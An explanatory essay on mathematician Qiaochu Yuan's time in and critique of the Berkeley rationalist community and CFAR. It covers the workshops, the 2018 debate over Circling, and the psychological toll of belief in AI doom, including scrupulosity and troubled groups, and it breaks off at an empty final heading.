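# Why Qiaochu Yuan left the rationalist community, and Yuan's critique of it

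## Yuan, the rationalist community and CFAR

Qiaochu Yuan is a mathematician who joined the rationalist community in Berkeley, California, in 2013 and later became one of its public critics. The community is centered on the online forum LessWrong and its social scene in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members try to reason better, and many fear that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity, an outcome they call AI doom. Yuan criticizes the community mainly for what its explicit, argued style of reasoning leaves out and for what belief in AI doom did to Yuan's life.

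Unlike many critics of the rationalists, Yuan took the community's training, taught it to others and praised it in writing at the time, so readers can compare Yuan's later complaints with that earlier enthusiasm. Yuan's writing also drew attention on the LessWrong forum. It earned nearly 16,000 points of "karma", the site's tally of readers' votes, and one essay of April 2013, *Privileging the Question*, received 312 comments.

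### Why thinking better and AI safety became one project

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases. According to Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor to the blog, spun the forum off in 2009 as a place to practise "applied rationality". His long series of essays on how to think, which readers call the Sequences, became the community's shared curriculum. He also worked on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studied how to build "Friendly AI", meaning a very capable AI whose goals are safe for people. MIRI needed recruits, and its *2013 in Review* lists finding researchers to hire full-time as one of three goals for that year's research workshops.

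The third organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), grew out of a frustration within the second. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes an account that says Yudkowsky had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to find a way around this. A week-long "minicamp" in rationality followed that summer, and then a longer "boot camp". According to CFAR's own site, Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the organisation in 2012. It began to sell the training as workshops.

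An argument connected the two aims. If AI might end humanity, and intelligent people cannot think clearly about so strange a claim, then someone has to teach them to think before anyone can usefully discuss it with them. Those who learn will then see the danger, and a few will go on to work on it. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but when a course exists partly because people failed to take AI risk seriously, the people running it can easily come to treat taking it seriously as a sign that the course has worked.

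CFAR's own people disagreed about how far it was really an AI project. Its paid workshops from 2013 on drew participants who had never read the Sequences, and CFAR staff later recalled describing a local politician, a police officer and a Spanish teacher among them. Leah, an instructor there for a year, wrote that some colleagues clearly saw the job as their best contribution to reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final), but that this was not Leah's own reason for being there. By December 2016 CFAR had announced a new focus on AI safety, and supporters who had wanted it to stay neutral between causes argued with the staff about the change. In CFAR's *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), the staff offered to explain why they did a lot of recruiting for AI alignment research but would not be happy doing only that.

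In Berkeley the people involved in the project were also neighbours. *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission*, an essay that a community organiser there wrote late in the decade, describes the community from inside. A friend had told the organiser that people in New York went to "rationality club" once a week, while people in Berkeley lived in a small village and met each other on the way to the grocery store. The essay puts the community at about 300 people. They had come either for the Village, a home among like-minded people, or for the Mission, which the organiser defined broadly as making sure everyone can flourish. The Village had formed, though, around people with a narrower worry. They had noticed that nobody was doing anything about AI and that people were remarkably bad at thinking about it, and they had moved to Berkeley to work on both problems.

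The organiser thought the Village drew its energy from the Mission and would not hold together without it, citing several clubs of ex-religious atheists that had failed because they offered their members nothing special. The essay concedes that the Mission cannot offer psychological safety, and that some people who follow their moral beliefs to their logical conclusion become depressed. A commenter under *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission* argued that someone whose income depends on a mission starts to feel that the mission is good because it feeds them, and to hear criticism of it as a threat to their livelihood. The commenter thought the effect was worse when the person's home and friends were tied to the mission too. The organiser called this the strongest argument for a village without a mission at its centre, but replied that people would grow too attached to whatever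 else they put there.

### What happened at a workshop

A CFAR workshop was a residential course lasting four to four and a half days. In CFAR's *Sample Schedule*, participants met the instructors over conversation and games on the first evening, then attended an opening session against the "straw Vulcan", the popular picture of a rational person as someone like Spock who cannot deal with emotion. An hour later they began a "bugs list" of things they wanted to fix in their lives. Classes filled the following days. Yuan (2013) reported in *Thoughts on the January CFAR workshop* that conversations ran late into the night and that everyone was short of sleep by the end.

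One class from January 2013, "againstness", gives a good idea of what the teaching was like. Its subject was the bodily state of being set against something, as in a heated argument, which the instructors explained as the fight-or-flight branch of the nervous system dominating the branch that calms the body. A participant copied out the worksheet in the discussion under Yuan's post. It goes roughly like this:

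1. Notice the state. The signs are hunched shoulders, a hand rubbing the neck, arms that shield the belly, tight muscles.
2. Be grateful for the chance to practise letting go under bad conditions.
3. If another person is involved, model that person in enough detail to see why their behaviour looks sensible to them, and try to feel that the two of you are on the same side.
4. Open the posture, with shoulders back and spine upright. Breathe deeply and low without forcing it. Relax the hands, arms, shoulders and eyes.

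An instructor then deliberately put participants under stress to test the method. They ran through the steps while Smith, who taught the unit, watched their bodies and told them how well it was working. The participant who posted the worksheet had since used the gratitude step and the physical steps several times and found them "reasonably effective", but had hardly tried the others and doubted that people could easily spot the signs in themselves. This is one person's impression from soon after the event, and the only real way to judge the method was to have an experienced instructor watch. "CFAR-style practice" generally meant turning a piece of psychology or physiology into a short procedure, which people tried in their own lives and kept if it seemed to help.

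Salamon saw the techniques as a way to teach something else. A year later, answering a reader who thought that Yuan had gained more from the company at the workshop than from the techniques, Salamon compared them to a first programming language. A student learns loops and syntax, but also gains a lasting knack for thinking like a computer scientist, which makes a second language faster to learn. In the same way, the techniques were exercises for something harder to name, including a gut-level expectation that problems can be solved and that impressive skills consist of simple parts. This may well be true, but it makes the training hard to assess, since a participant who drops every technique can still count as a success.

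CFAR (2025) counts about 60 such workshops between 2012 and early 2020, after which it "declared narrative bankruptcy". After about five years of near-silence, it returned with two pilot workshops, one in California in November 2025 and one near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. It also asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", because it no longer wanted to seem like the one canonical place for the subject. It now works mostly remotely, with about eight part-time curriculum developers. The new workshops mix the classic material with newer exercises aimed at what CFAR calls honouring "who-ness", and the staff describe the effort as an experiment. Leah thought the difference was one of attitude, because the new CFAR explores, while the old one could treat thoughtful people as an input and possible AI risk researchers as the output.

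### Yuan's part in it

Yuan attended the January 2013 workshop at Salamon's invitation and came away delighted. Several of the lessons in Yuan's write-up concern what Yuan and others would later find missing from rationalist life. Yuan wrote that the mind is embodied, and admitted to having long modelled it as separate from the body. Yuan also wrote that emotions are data about what is going on in one's mind, and that introspection is unreliable, so people have to find out their own motives indirectly. In the test Yuan gave for this, someone who believes they do X to bring about Y imagines that Y has already happened and asks whether they would still want to do X. If they would, they probably have other reasons for doing it.

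So CFAR did not teach people to ignore their feelings. But the same list calls emotions "tools" and recommends tricking one's mind into curiosity or into enjoying useful tasks. On this view, a feeling gives a person information and can then be adjusted to serve goals the person has already chosen. The list does not discuss whether a feeling could also be a reason to change those goals.

Yuan was a volunteer at CFAR. In a follow-up in *The January 2013 CFAR workshop*, Yuan (2014) mentioned visiting the March 2013 workshop, teaching at the July one, and teaching at SPARC, a related summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers. Yuan's undated LessWrong profile describes an "occasional volunteer instructor and mentor at CFAR" who was also on trial for a job at MIRI. In May 2017 Yuan was still close enough to CFAR to post the notice for a workshop in Seattle that June.

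In the 2014 follow-up, Yuan judged the workshop's effect on Yuan's life "large and persistent", and positive, but added that living near Berkeley had brought far more contact with CFAR than an ordinary participant would get. Yuan had found most of the specific techniques a chore and had not kept using them. One exception was the "next action", which replaces a task like "do my taxes", vague and big enough to put off until the deadline, with the next physical step, such as finding the tax forms and putting them on the desk. The larger gain was a change in self-image. Yuan had identified as "good at math" and hopeless at practical matters, and had used this as an excuse, but now reported unblocking a bathroom sink with the handle of a plunger. Yuan had also begun to log how productive each half hour was, but this produced too much guilt about relaxing, so Yuan changed the system to score intention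 as well.

By the end of the decade, Yuan wrote of having gradually become averse to every CFAR technique, to the point of never using them alone. This partly repeats the 2014 verdict, without the good humour, though it is hard to reconcile with Yuan's having used next actions "constantly" at that time. Yuan also gave a new explanation, in reply to someone who worked with clients on emotional problems and had described "meta-issues", habits that stop a person from looking at the problem at all. For instance, a client who needs to be a good student will not report honestly that an exercise is failing. Yuan thought CFAR's techniques had never caught such habits systematically, and found this "deeply ironic" in an organisation so fond of thinking about thinking.

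In a reply to the essay on the Village and the Mission, Yuan also reported having "mostly given up" on the Berkeley community as a possible village. Yuan thought that the people who came had been selected for being bad at village life, and that something deeply toxic in the community had to do with how the Mission affected people's psychology. In another comment Yuan renounced "individual rationality" altogether, writing, "It's group rationality or nothing." This suggests that at this stage Yuan objected to a lonely, willpower-driven way of pursuing reason rather than to reason itself.

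"Post-rationalist" is a loose label often given to people whom the rationalist community shaped and who now give more weight to emotion, practice and intuition. *Postrationality, An Oral History* defines the movement by its relation to the rationalist one, and The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* describes a wider "postrationalist turn" in Silicon Valley towards religion, myth and the mystical. The label fits Yuan's later interests well enough, but Yuan does not use it in the LessWrong posts about CFAR or the comments about Berkeley, and the critique does not depend on it.

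### What the evidence can show

Yuan's critique is scattered across forum comments, posts on X and one press interview. Yuan never set it out in a book or a long public essay.

The signed comments on LessWrong are the best evidence of what Yuan thought at the time. But they are replies to particular people, written in the community's jargon, and Yuan called the one about Berkeley a "brain dump". The posts on X are later and address a general audience. They can establish that Yuan holds a view, but they are usually too short to give the reasons for it. The interview, which Bloomberg Businessweek published in 2023, is a connected account of Yuan's life, based on memory and a journalist's selection. It is good evidence of how Yuan now understands those years but much weaker evidence of what caused what, and it cannot show how common Yuan's experience was among the few hundred people who lived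 in the same village.

Before the comment about Berkeley, Yuan had written a fuller account, a 20-page document on what was wrong there, and shared it privately with some members of the community. Yuan did not plan to publish it, but became more inclined to write a public draft after a mostly positive response and a number of requests, several from community organisers.

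## The 2018 argument over Circling and what reasoning leaves out

In early 2018, before mostly giving up on Berkeley, Yuan joined an argument on LessWrong over Circling, a group conversation practice in which people say what they notice in themselves and each other as it happens. Some regulars thought it had changed their lives, while others thought it looked like the way into a cult. Yuan argued for the practice, which might have helped in Berkeley, and in those weeks explained most fully what explicit reasoning left out.

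### What happens in a circle

In Circling, four to twelve people usually sit down together, though a circle can have as few as two or more than fifty. They agree on a few principles, such as "own your experience", which means saying what you feel and think rather than how things are. A facilitator keeps time and otherwise takes part like everyone else. An "organic" circle has no set topic. In a "birthday" circle, the group attends to one person and tries to imagine being them.

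Most of the talk is about what is happening in the room. Suppose a woman says that her stomach has tightened and that she imagines the others find her boring. Friends at a dinner would reassure her and move on. In a circle, she might ask the man opposite whether he is bored. He might answer that his attention drifted during her story about work but came back when she mentioned her stomach. Then she says what it is like to hear that, and the facilitator may ask where in her body she notices it.

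She tested a belief about other people that she would probably never have said aloud, and she did it while she was still afraid. Practitioners think the timing matters, because someone who is upset may be readier to revise a belief than someone who discusses it calmly a week later. *Circling as Cousin to Rationality*, an essay by a trained facilitator, defends the practice on these grounds. It describes a tight feedback loop between people's guesses about each other and what they find out, and calls this a kind of empiricism about human connection.

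However, the loop is only as reliable as the answers. The man may be bored but too kind to say so, and a group that prizes openness gives him a reason to say something that sounds open.

CFAR also experimented with Circling, which made some rationalists nervous. A staff member later explained that many promising people around the organisation seemed bad at sensing what others were feeling in conversation. This also looked like a handicap in research, since people often have early hunches about which line of work to pursue before they can put them into words. So CFAR went to people who specialised in that kind of sensing. The staff member admitted that a few colleagues had seemed to like Circling for its own sake and had talked about it in ways that felt unhealthy for clear thinking.

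### What Yuan said it taught

Yuan's longest defence came in March 2018, in a discussion of whether rationalists could get motivation and meaning from the psychologist Jordan Peterson. Yuan thought they were short of both. Yuan wrote that, in the six years since first reading the Sequences, almost all of Yuan's work towards saving the world had been on projects where somebody else asked for help. Yuan described spending an embarrassing amount of the remaining time on television, video games and the internet to avoid dealing with being sad and lonely. Yuan had avoided the subject even at CFAR workshops because it was too painful to think about.

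Yuan reported that the problem had "more or less got solved" at the beginning of February, after about a year of effort. Yuan credited Circling, tantra workshops, a course called the Authentic Man Program and a better diet, none of which a sceptical rationalist would recognise as better reasoning.

One skill Yuan described practising in circles was separating a strong emotional reaction to what was happening from the best hypothesis about what was happening. Yuan's test for this was whether, when you get very angry with someone, you automatically believe that they are a terrible person. So Yuan was claiming that Circling improved judgement as well as mood, and the claim about judgement should interest rationalists and others who care mainly about having true beliefs.

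Yuan argued that the lesson, like many ordinary skills, was hard to teach in writing. Nobody learns basketball from text. Even in pure mathematics, where there is no laboratory work to learn, graduate students have advisers, and great advisers often have great students, so advisers are passing on something that is hard to write down. Yuan thought LessWrong readers underrated this difficulty because school rewards whatever can be learned from text, and because the forum had attracted people who enjoyed learning from very long essays.

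So a person who accepts only what someone can argue for in writing will miss some true things. Yuan warned that if you hold only beliefs you could defend to LessWrong's satisfaction, you are selecting them too much for being defensible there and too little for being true. CFAR co-founder Valentine Smith had recently posted about an experience of "enlightenment", and Yuan thought readers had punished Smith for not making a weaker claim that was easier to defend. Yuan admitted to stating weaker versions of some beliefs for this reason, so the threads probably understate what Yuan thought.

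Yuan applied the same idea to the Sequences. A reader wanted to correct Yudkowsky's line "arguments are soldiers" to something like "arguments can be thought of as soldiers". Yuan replied that the line was poetry, meant to shock the reader into a different frame (a way of seeing that determines which facts and choices seem to matter). In Yuan's view, the corrected sentence would be more accurate but would not get through "to any part of you that matters". On this account, even the founding texts of rationalism influenced readers partly by means other than argument.

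### The rider and the elephant

Yuan generalized the complaint in *Are you the rider or the elephant?*, posted on 21 February 2018. The elephant stands for the fast, intuitive and emotional part of the mind, and the rider for the slow, verbal, deliberate part. CFAR said it wanted the two to work as a team, but many people Yuan met at its introductory workshops seemed to think of themselves as riders and to treat their elephants as "annoying pets" they had to manage before getting on with their lives. Yuan identified mostly with the elephant and regarded the rider as at best a helpful adviser. Yuan thought some things that mattered even for rationality could pass only from elephant to elephant.

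This goes further than Yuan's list of lessons from 2013. If the elephant is the one who wants things, then a feeling can be a reason against a goal as well as a help in reaching it.

The comments under *Are you the rider or the elephant?* contain several good objections. One reader doubted that the mind divides into a rider and an elephant, since deliberate thought constantly relies on fast, unconscious processes. Another accepted that people can communicate without words, but not that the rider is unable to understand what they communicated. A colour-blind person cannot see red, but can grasp that other people distinguish two objects by a property he does not perceive. This seems right only up to a point, because an explanation can tell someone that a skill exists and what it is good for without giving them the skill.

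A third exchange concerned what the elephant wants. A defender of elephants gave the example of a person who means to work, ends up watching television, and sides with the part that wanted the television, or wanted something it was trying to get from television. Someone replied with a comic whose point was that our urges are often terrible ideas. The answer was that a neglected child may also say wild things when an adult finally listens, and that this is no reason to stop listening. That is fair, but somebody still has to decide which of the elephant's demands are the real ones, and that seems to be the rider's job.

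### How would anyone know?

The sceptics' strongest objection was that if people can neither describe nor test for a benefit, nobody can tell it apart from self-deception or the pressure of a friendly group. This objection did not depend on any theory of the mind. One reader pointed out that insiders gain status by claiming inner breakthroughs that outsiders can hardly verify.

Another reader asked what LessWrong would look like if one of its subgroups were losing its mind. The reader predicted that a few rude people would ask what had happened to the members and why they thought they were better off, the members would answer indignantly and vaguely, and community-minded people would tell the rude people to stop. The reader did not believe that the Berkeley enthusiasts were losing their minds, but thought the forum would look much the same if they were.

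Yuan conceded that the public evidence could hardly rule out the possibility that people like Yuan and Smith were losing their minds while becoming more charismatic and better at manipulation.

Some people also gave direct testimony about group pressure. One participant, whom Circling's founder, Guy Sengstock, had circled in person, said it felt like plain hypnosis, a quick route to tears, gratitude and a very receptive state of mind. A practitioner with more than 400 hours of experience replied that no school of Circling taught hypnosis. But people can produce that effect without intending to, and someone else had heard facilitators boast of making people cry. Someone who had circled at a CFAR workshop worried about "status grabs". One person can attack another by presenting the attack as a report about feelings, and a circle's rules discourage the group from disapproving, which is the usual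 defence.

Yuan and other defenders had several replies. The first was a prediction that, over the next few years, Yuan would help people at CFAR workshops with a class of difficult emotional problems, and that those people would become happier, more productive and less likely to burn out. Yuan also said that anyone who had known Yuan a year earlier would confirm the change, and named friends readers could ask.

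Yuan's second reply was that the objection would also rule out films and persuasive essays, which change people's minds by means other than evidence and which rationalists do not avoid. LessWrong's members also could not easily judge the risk in the site's founding texts, because they were the people who had liked them. The reader who had raised the problem of verification answered that people know from experience roughly how dangerous films are, and that mystical practice looks much more dangerous.

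Yuan's third reply was that the critics were claiming more than Yuan was. Yuan wanted rationalists to be free to try practices like Circling without others calling them reckless or manipulative. The most persistent critic held that the practices would harm nearly everyone, and LessWrong readers especially, and said that hard work had been enough to fill the critic's own life with meaning. Yuan thought the critic was generalising from one person. Yuan's reply succeeds as an argument for tolerance, but it gives no reason to think that Circling works.

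The comparison with basketball does not close that gap either. A coach cannot put a jump shot into words, but anyone can see whether the ball goes in, and a good adviser's students prove theorems that strangers can check. The sceptics could therefore have accepted everything Yuan said about the limits of text and still asked what results of Circling an outsider could check. Yuan's predictions began to answer that question, but they had no comparison group and no measure fixed beforehand. One reader proposed that a small group try the practices gradually, document everything and publish it. Yuan responded to the fear of being swept away by emotion, suggesting that people have the experience and think about it afterwards, but did not address the proposal.

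The closest thing to outside evidence is a comment under *Are you the rider or the elephant?*. The commenter found that Yuan had become more fun to interact with, and knew of at least two other people whom Circling and related practices had improved in the same way. The commenter also knew of at least two people who had become much worse company, probably for the same reason. The commenter thought the changes were too large to be noise, but the comment covers only a handful of people, with mixed results.

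The argument left two questions open. Yuan could not say how skilled a person must be at separating feelings from beliefs before it is safe to go further, and agreed that the risks probably grow as people do. It also remained unsettled whether Circling changes the standard people use to judge it. The practitioner with 400 hours later passed 1,000, still thought well of Circling, and reported having lost some touch with what "rationality" was. A reader took that as a sign that Circling may draw people away from LessWrong's way of thinking, and said this could mean they had outgrown it or now thought less clearly.

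### The charge of being "disembodied"

Other critics found a similar fault to the one Yuan saw in the riders, and in a 2022 LessWrong discussion of post-rationalists they called the Sequences "disembodied". Embodiment means attending to bodily feeling and emotion as sources of information. The critics mostly accepted what the essays state but objected to their "vibe", the sense a reader gets of what it is like to be the author. One critic described that as a very smart mind that has forgotten it has a body. Readers then copied the manner, whatever they read in the essays about feelings.

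LessWrong's defenders replied that the forum had never opposed emotion. One cited a passage in the Sequences according to which fear is the rational response to a hot iron approaching your face, and found the early essays almost desperate in tone. A critic answered that desperate people often cut themselves off from their feelings. The defender then asked whether emotional and unemotional writing both counted as disembodied, and what an embodied version of the Sequences would look like. Another participant complained that an author cannot answer the accusation that a text "vibed" something not stated in it.

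Yuan's charge is easier to check because Yuan described how people behaved at workshops, and an observer could see whether they really do treat their feelings as a nuisance. The defence that the texts welcome emotion does not answer a charge about behaviour. One defender went further and said that good rationalists do not make the mistake of believing that "all thinking should be explicit". If so, Yuan was criticising rationalists for being bad at rationality, and the two sides disagreed less than it seemed.

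*Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), an anonymous essay hostile to post-rationalism, describes a deeper disagreement. Yudkowsky had hoped that seeing the truth and succeeding in life would nearly always go together. Some post-rationalists concluded that they do not, and that believing what is fashionable can be useful when being wrong has no consequences. Yuan did not argue for that in 2018. Yuan thought that people with strong habits of reasoning were best equipped to explore risky practices, and that whatever the mystics knew could probably be separated from the mysticism, though hardly anyone had yet done so.

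One writer had helped spread post-rationalist ideas early on to get people out of the disembodied style, but came to regret it because the ideas attracted many people who had never learned to reason carefully. Another commenter suspected that the disembodied style is useful, since a person absorbed in immediate feeling may find it harder to care a thousand times more about a thousand deaths than about one.

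### What Yuan took up next

The evidence for Yuan's later practices comes from signed LessWrong comments, not the posts on X. After Circling, Yuan attended a workshop on the "bio-emotive framework", a method of emotional work in which Yuan traced a present reaction back to a related memory. Yuan came to understand "being present" differently, seeing people who are not present as often, in a real sense, in the past. Yuan also liked a ritual from "authentic relating" workshops, which are related to Circling. Someone asks whether everyone agrees to hold an intention, and people raise their hands and look around the room. Afterwards they remind each other of the intention and reward each other for following through, so following through takes almost no willpower.

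Willpower itself had become a problem for Yuan, who described an "inner tyrant", a copy of the parents and teachers who once made a person do things, which keeps giving orders in adult life. Eventually other parts of the person rebel, and then any use of willpower feels like surrender. Yuan had been in roughly this state for most of 2017 and 2018 and was probably still in it to some extent. This is hard to reconcile with Yuan's announcement in March 2018 that the trouble with motivation was more or less over. Yuan reported elsewhere that ambition had risen sharply with more personal work, so the gain may have been real, but it was less complete than it had seemed after one month.

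Yuan also became more careful about Circling. Yuan wrote that with a calm and skilled facilitator, people can notice how a sensation sets off a feeling, which then sets off a thought, and can begin to work on those links. A less skilled facilitator brings up feelings without resolving them and, in the worst case, retraumatises someone.

Anna Salamon's account of why CFAR achieved less than it had hoped makes Yuan's diagnosis harder to accept as it stands. Salamon compared CFAR's obstacles with those of self-help and of the human potential movement, the wave of encounter groups and new therapies that spread from California in the 1960s. Those groups had plenty of bodily feeling and emotional honesty, and Circling closely resembles them. If they got stuck on the same obstacles as CFAR, then too much explicit reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, and adding Circling would not be enough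 to solve the problem. One LessWrong commenter thought people underestimate how hard it is to undo habits of mind from upbringing and education, which any method would have to contend with.

Yuan's own experience suggests the same. After the bio-emotive workshop, Yuan was still finding "towers" of the meta-issues that CFAR's techniques had missed, including some that prevented anyone from looking at them. Until then, Yuan had also given little thought to memory's role in emotional trouble, and suspected this was because Circling focuses on the present moment.

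## What belief in AI doom did: Yuan's account of 2023

In 2018 Yuan mostly criticised how rationalists reason. In a 2023 interview with Ellen Huet for a Bloomberg Businessweek feature, Yuan described how one of their conclusions, AI doom, had affected Yuan's life.

Yuan started spending time with the rationalists in 2013, while a mathematics PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Huet, Yuan then came to take seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity in 20 years. Yuan left graduate school, stopped planning for retirement and drifted away from old friends who were not giving all their time to preventing the catastrophe. Yuan also described an unspoken feeling in the group that its members were the chosen few, smart enough to see the truth and save the world, and therefore "cosmically significant".

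Yuan concluded from this that you can get people to do "all sorts of crazy stuff" by convincing them that it will help prevent the end of the world, and that once a person is in that frame of mind, "it really distorts your ability to care about anything else".

Some of what Yuan did follows from believing in AI doom more easily than the rest. A PhD is a poor use of several years if the world may have only 20 left and you could help save it. Giving up on retirement is harder to justify, because someone who gives humanity a 50% chance still has about half the usual reason to save for it. Losing friends hardly follows, since someone who expects the world to end could just as well decide to see more of them.

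The belief in AI doom seems to have weakened Yuan's other commitments without leading to steady work on saving the world. In 2018, Yuan had admitted to doing almost all of that work only when somebody else asked for help.

### From a belief to a narrower life

Yuan described where this process starts and where it ends, but left out most of the middle. It probably goes something like this:

1. A person comes to believe that AI may kill everyone within a couple of decades. This is Yuan's starting point.
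2. The stakes then dwarf everything else. Suppose that a year of someone's work lowers the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million. With eight billion people alive, that year saves 80 lives on average, and far more if future generations count. Yuan did not give this calculation, so the step is an inference.
3. Duty no longer has a stopping point. On the same figures, a two-week holiday costs about three lives. This is also an inference, although it fits Yuan's drifting away from friends who were not working on the problem all the time.
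4. Concern narrows to the one problem. This is Yuan's own claim.
5. The person becomes easy to manipulate. Yuan said this too. The likely reason is that anyone who can present a request as a way to prevent extinction has an argument that outweighs every ordinary objection.

The weakest part of the arithmetic is the one-in-a-hundred-million figure, which nobody can measure. For many kinds of work, nobody even knows whether the effect is positive. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Huet that she had never been clear how people could tell that their work was making AI safer. She thought people deferred to high-status members who said it was important. So a person may feel an enormous duty but rely on others to tell them what it involves.

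Anna Salamon of CFAR noticed something similar in other people. Over 12 years, Salamon had talked with perhaps a few hundred people who were coming to take such scenarios seriously, and guessed that this was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. It could make people doubt that they were allowed to rest or to spend money on themselves. In one of Salamon's examples, somebody who used to buy hot cocoa now wonders whether buying it means not caring. In another, somebody goes to the beach because it is on a to-do list, and cannot enjoy it. These are impressions from conversations, but Salamon took the danger seriously and had no reason to exaggerate the harm of believing in it.

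### Scrupulosity

Salamon's cocoa drinker shows signs of scrupulosity, which is persistent, excessive guilt or worry about failing a moral duty. The best-documented examples come from effective altruism, a movement closely tied to the rationalists whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. In his notes on the movement, Michael Nielsen (2022) quotes a former member, Nick Cammarata, whose inner voice in early 2016 converted any money he spent, such as on dinner, into a "death counter" of the lives it could have saved. Most effective altruists he told found this reasonable.

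Nielsen also retells a story from a book by the philosopher Peter Singer about Julia Wise, an early effective altruist. In the supermarket, Wise used to ask herself whether she needed ice cream as much as a poor woman elsewhere needed a vaccination for her child. For a time she thought it would be immoral for her to have children. It helped when she and her husband set a budget for how much they would give away over the next six months and treated the rest as their own.

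Nielsen thinks such exceptions show that something is wrong with the principle. Someone who starts from a duty to do the most good must either accept all the consequences and be miserable, or keep adding exceptions for ice cream, children and dinner. Making exceptions is itself stressful, because one person has to set the limits while a movement sends clear and compelling messages about how to do more. Nielsen quotes an exchange in which someone says that "bad EAs" get caught in a "misery trap", and an effective altruist answers that this is a flaw in those people. *EA is bad for mental health*, a post by a critic within the movement, rejects that answer and argues that some of the conflict between EA and mental health will last unless the philosophy changes.

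Wise's solution would be harder to apply to AI doom. A donor can decide on 10% or 50% and know when she has given it, but there is no obvious percentage of your attention that you should give to preventing extinction. A deadline also makes it easy to postpone your own life until afterwards. Yuan did not use the word "scrupulosity" in the remarks to Huet, and drifting away from friends is not the same as feeling guilty about dinner. But Yuan had earlier felt a similar guilt about relaxing, when logging productive half hours.

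### Huet's next step, and the replies to it

Directly after Yuan's remark about caring, Huet wrote that this inability to care was clearest in the alleged mistreatment of women in the community. Huet, not Yuan, made this connection. Yuan was talking about how the frame affects what a person cares about, and was not a witness to the alleged mistreatment.

Huet had other evidence for the link. Five of the eight women she interviewed said that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. One woman told Huet that people in the community had said her allegations harmed the advancement of AI safety. In 2018 two people made abuse accusations against a man who had volunteered and worked for CFAR. A CFAR committee circulated a summary of its investigation into earlier claims. The summary largely cleared him and called him "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy". After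 an outcry, CFAR apologised, disbanded the committee and banned him from its events.

The committee's wording is the strongest support for Huet's argument, because the committee counted agreement with the mission in the man's favour. But organisations with no interest in AI also protect people they find useful. One reader on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site, saw similar patterns in Hollywood and the arts. People can find other excuses, though belief in AI doom may be an especially powerful one.

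Another reader there found the feature so misleading that it was hard not to think it deliberate. The reader said that it left most incidents undated, which made them look current though many were years old, and that it gave the impression the men had faced no consequences, though the community had shut some of them out. The reader went too far in saying that, to their knowledge, no MIRI researcher had had a psychotic break in about a decade. Huet's article says a MIRI employee spent three weeks in hospital with delusions in 2017.

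One person answered that the reader had understated how much support the accused men still had. Another pointed out that women could safely let a journalist print identifying details if the community had supported them, but not if they had faced retaliation. The cases people can look up are therefore likely to be the ones the community handled best, and they are weak evidence about the rest. The same person agreed that Huet should have given each man's standing in the community, both at the time and now. Somebody else added that some women may never have told the community anything, so it had no chance to respond.

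The complaint and the answer about selection both seem right. Neither undated incidents nor a few well-known bans can show how common abuse was in 2023. Neither the complaint nor the answer counts against what Yuan said about leaving graduate school and losing friends.

### The belief or the group

Yuan took up the belief and joined the group at around the same time, so Yuan's story alone cannot show which did the damage.

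The writer Sasha Chapin blames the group. In excerpts that a reader posted to the EA Forum as *Sasha Chapin on bad social norms in EA*, Chapin describes how a good norm turns bad. People agree that it is worth thinking about your effect on the world. They then give status to whoever seems to live by this most fully, and insecure members who depend on the group stop allowing themselves anything that doesn't fit the norm. Eventually they obey it even when alone. Senior members may not notice, because they see only a newcomer who admires them. Chapin thinks any set of principles can do this, and that rationalists and effective altruists are probably less toxic than the average group. If he is right, Yuan might have suffered in much the same way in a group devoted to something else.

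For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with groups around the community, some of which had gone badly wrong. The groups included Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival; Leverage Research, an organisation where some research groups came to believe in demons; and the Zizians, a loose group linked to six violent deaths. Most of the interviewees insisted that the groups' beliefs were the core of the problem, though isolation had made things worse. Academics, by contrast, often treat such beliefs as excuses for control by other means, such as isolation or lack of sleep.

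Brennan says much the same about AI as Yuan does. If humanity is about to go extinct, there seems little point in being a nurse or a novelist. But many people do not have the skills for AI safety work, so they attach themselves to any project that might help, and the unlucky ones end up in a bad group. Someone who thinks that depression or procrastination is keeping them from preventing human extinction will do anything to fix it.

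Brennan also found the feeling of cosmic significance that Yuan described. One interviewee who knew about the Zizians said they had a story in which they mattered and every action had great meaning. He thought this was empowering, but also a strong trigger for obsessing over whether you are a bad person. Grandiosity and scrupulosity can have the same source, because people who believe they matter enough to save the world can also believe they might ruin it. The feeling had some basis in how people approached the work, since the field was built on the idea that a small group of very smart people could save the world without anyone's help or permission, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

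However, the belief cannot be enough on its own to harm someone. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community, and he sincerely believed in the cause. He moved into Benton House, a shared house for talented young rationalists. In the mornings he told himself that the whole future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He thought in retrospect that nobody could keep this up forever, but he did learn to program, his mood improved, and he now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities.

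Brennan thinks good and bad groups differed mainly in what people did all day. People in the better ones learned to drive, wrote code or built a giant dome in the desert, and could see whether they had succeeded. People in the worse ones spent many hours in tense conversation about psychology and each other's motives. Brennan mentions Circling as one example of a wider Bay Area interest in the inner workings of the mind, and thinks obsessing over them tends to end badly even when everybody means well.

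This is awkward for Yuan, who had found relief in Circling and similar workshops. If Brennan is right, someone who feels crushed by AI doom may be better off with a job and some friends outside the community than with more emotional work inside it. However, a few evenings of Circling are very different from years of ten-hour arguments, and Yuan had also warned about unskilled facilitators. Brennan recommends keeping several groups of friends, keeping work, housing and therapy separate, and being more suspicious of a long, abstract argument if it concludes that nothing else matters.

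Brennan's ten interviews cannot settle the matter. The interviewees included former partners and former clients, which probably made them more candid but not representative. One suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional".

### Fear as the cause

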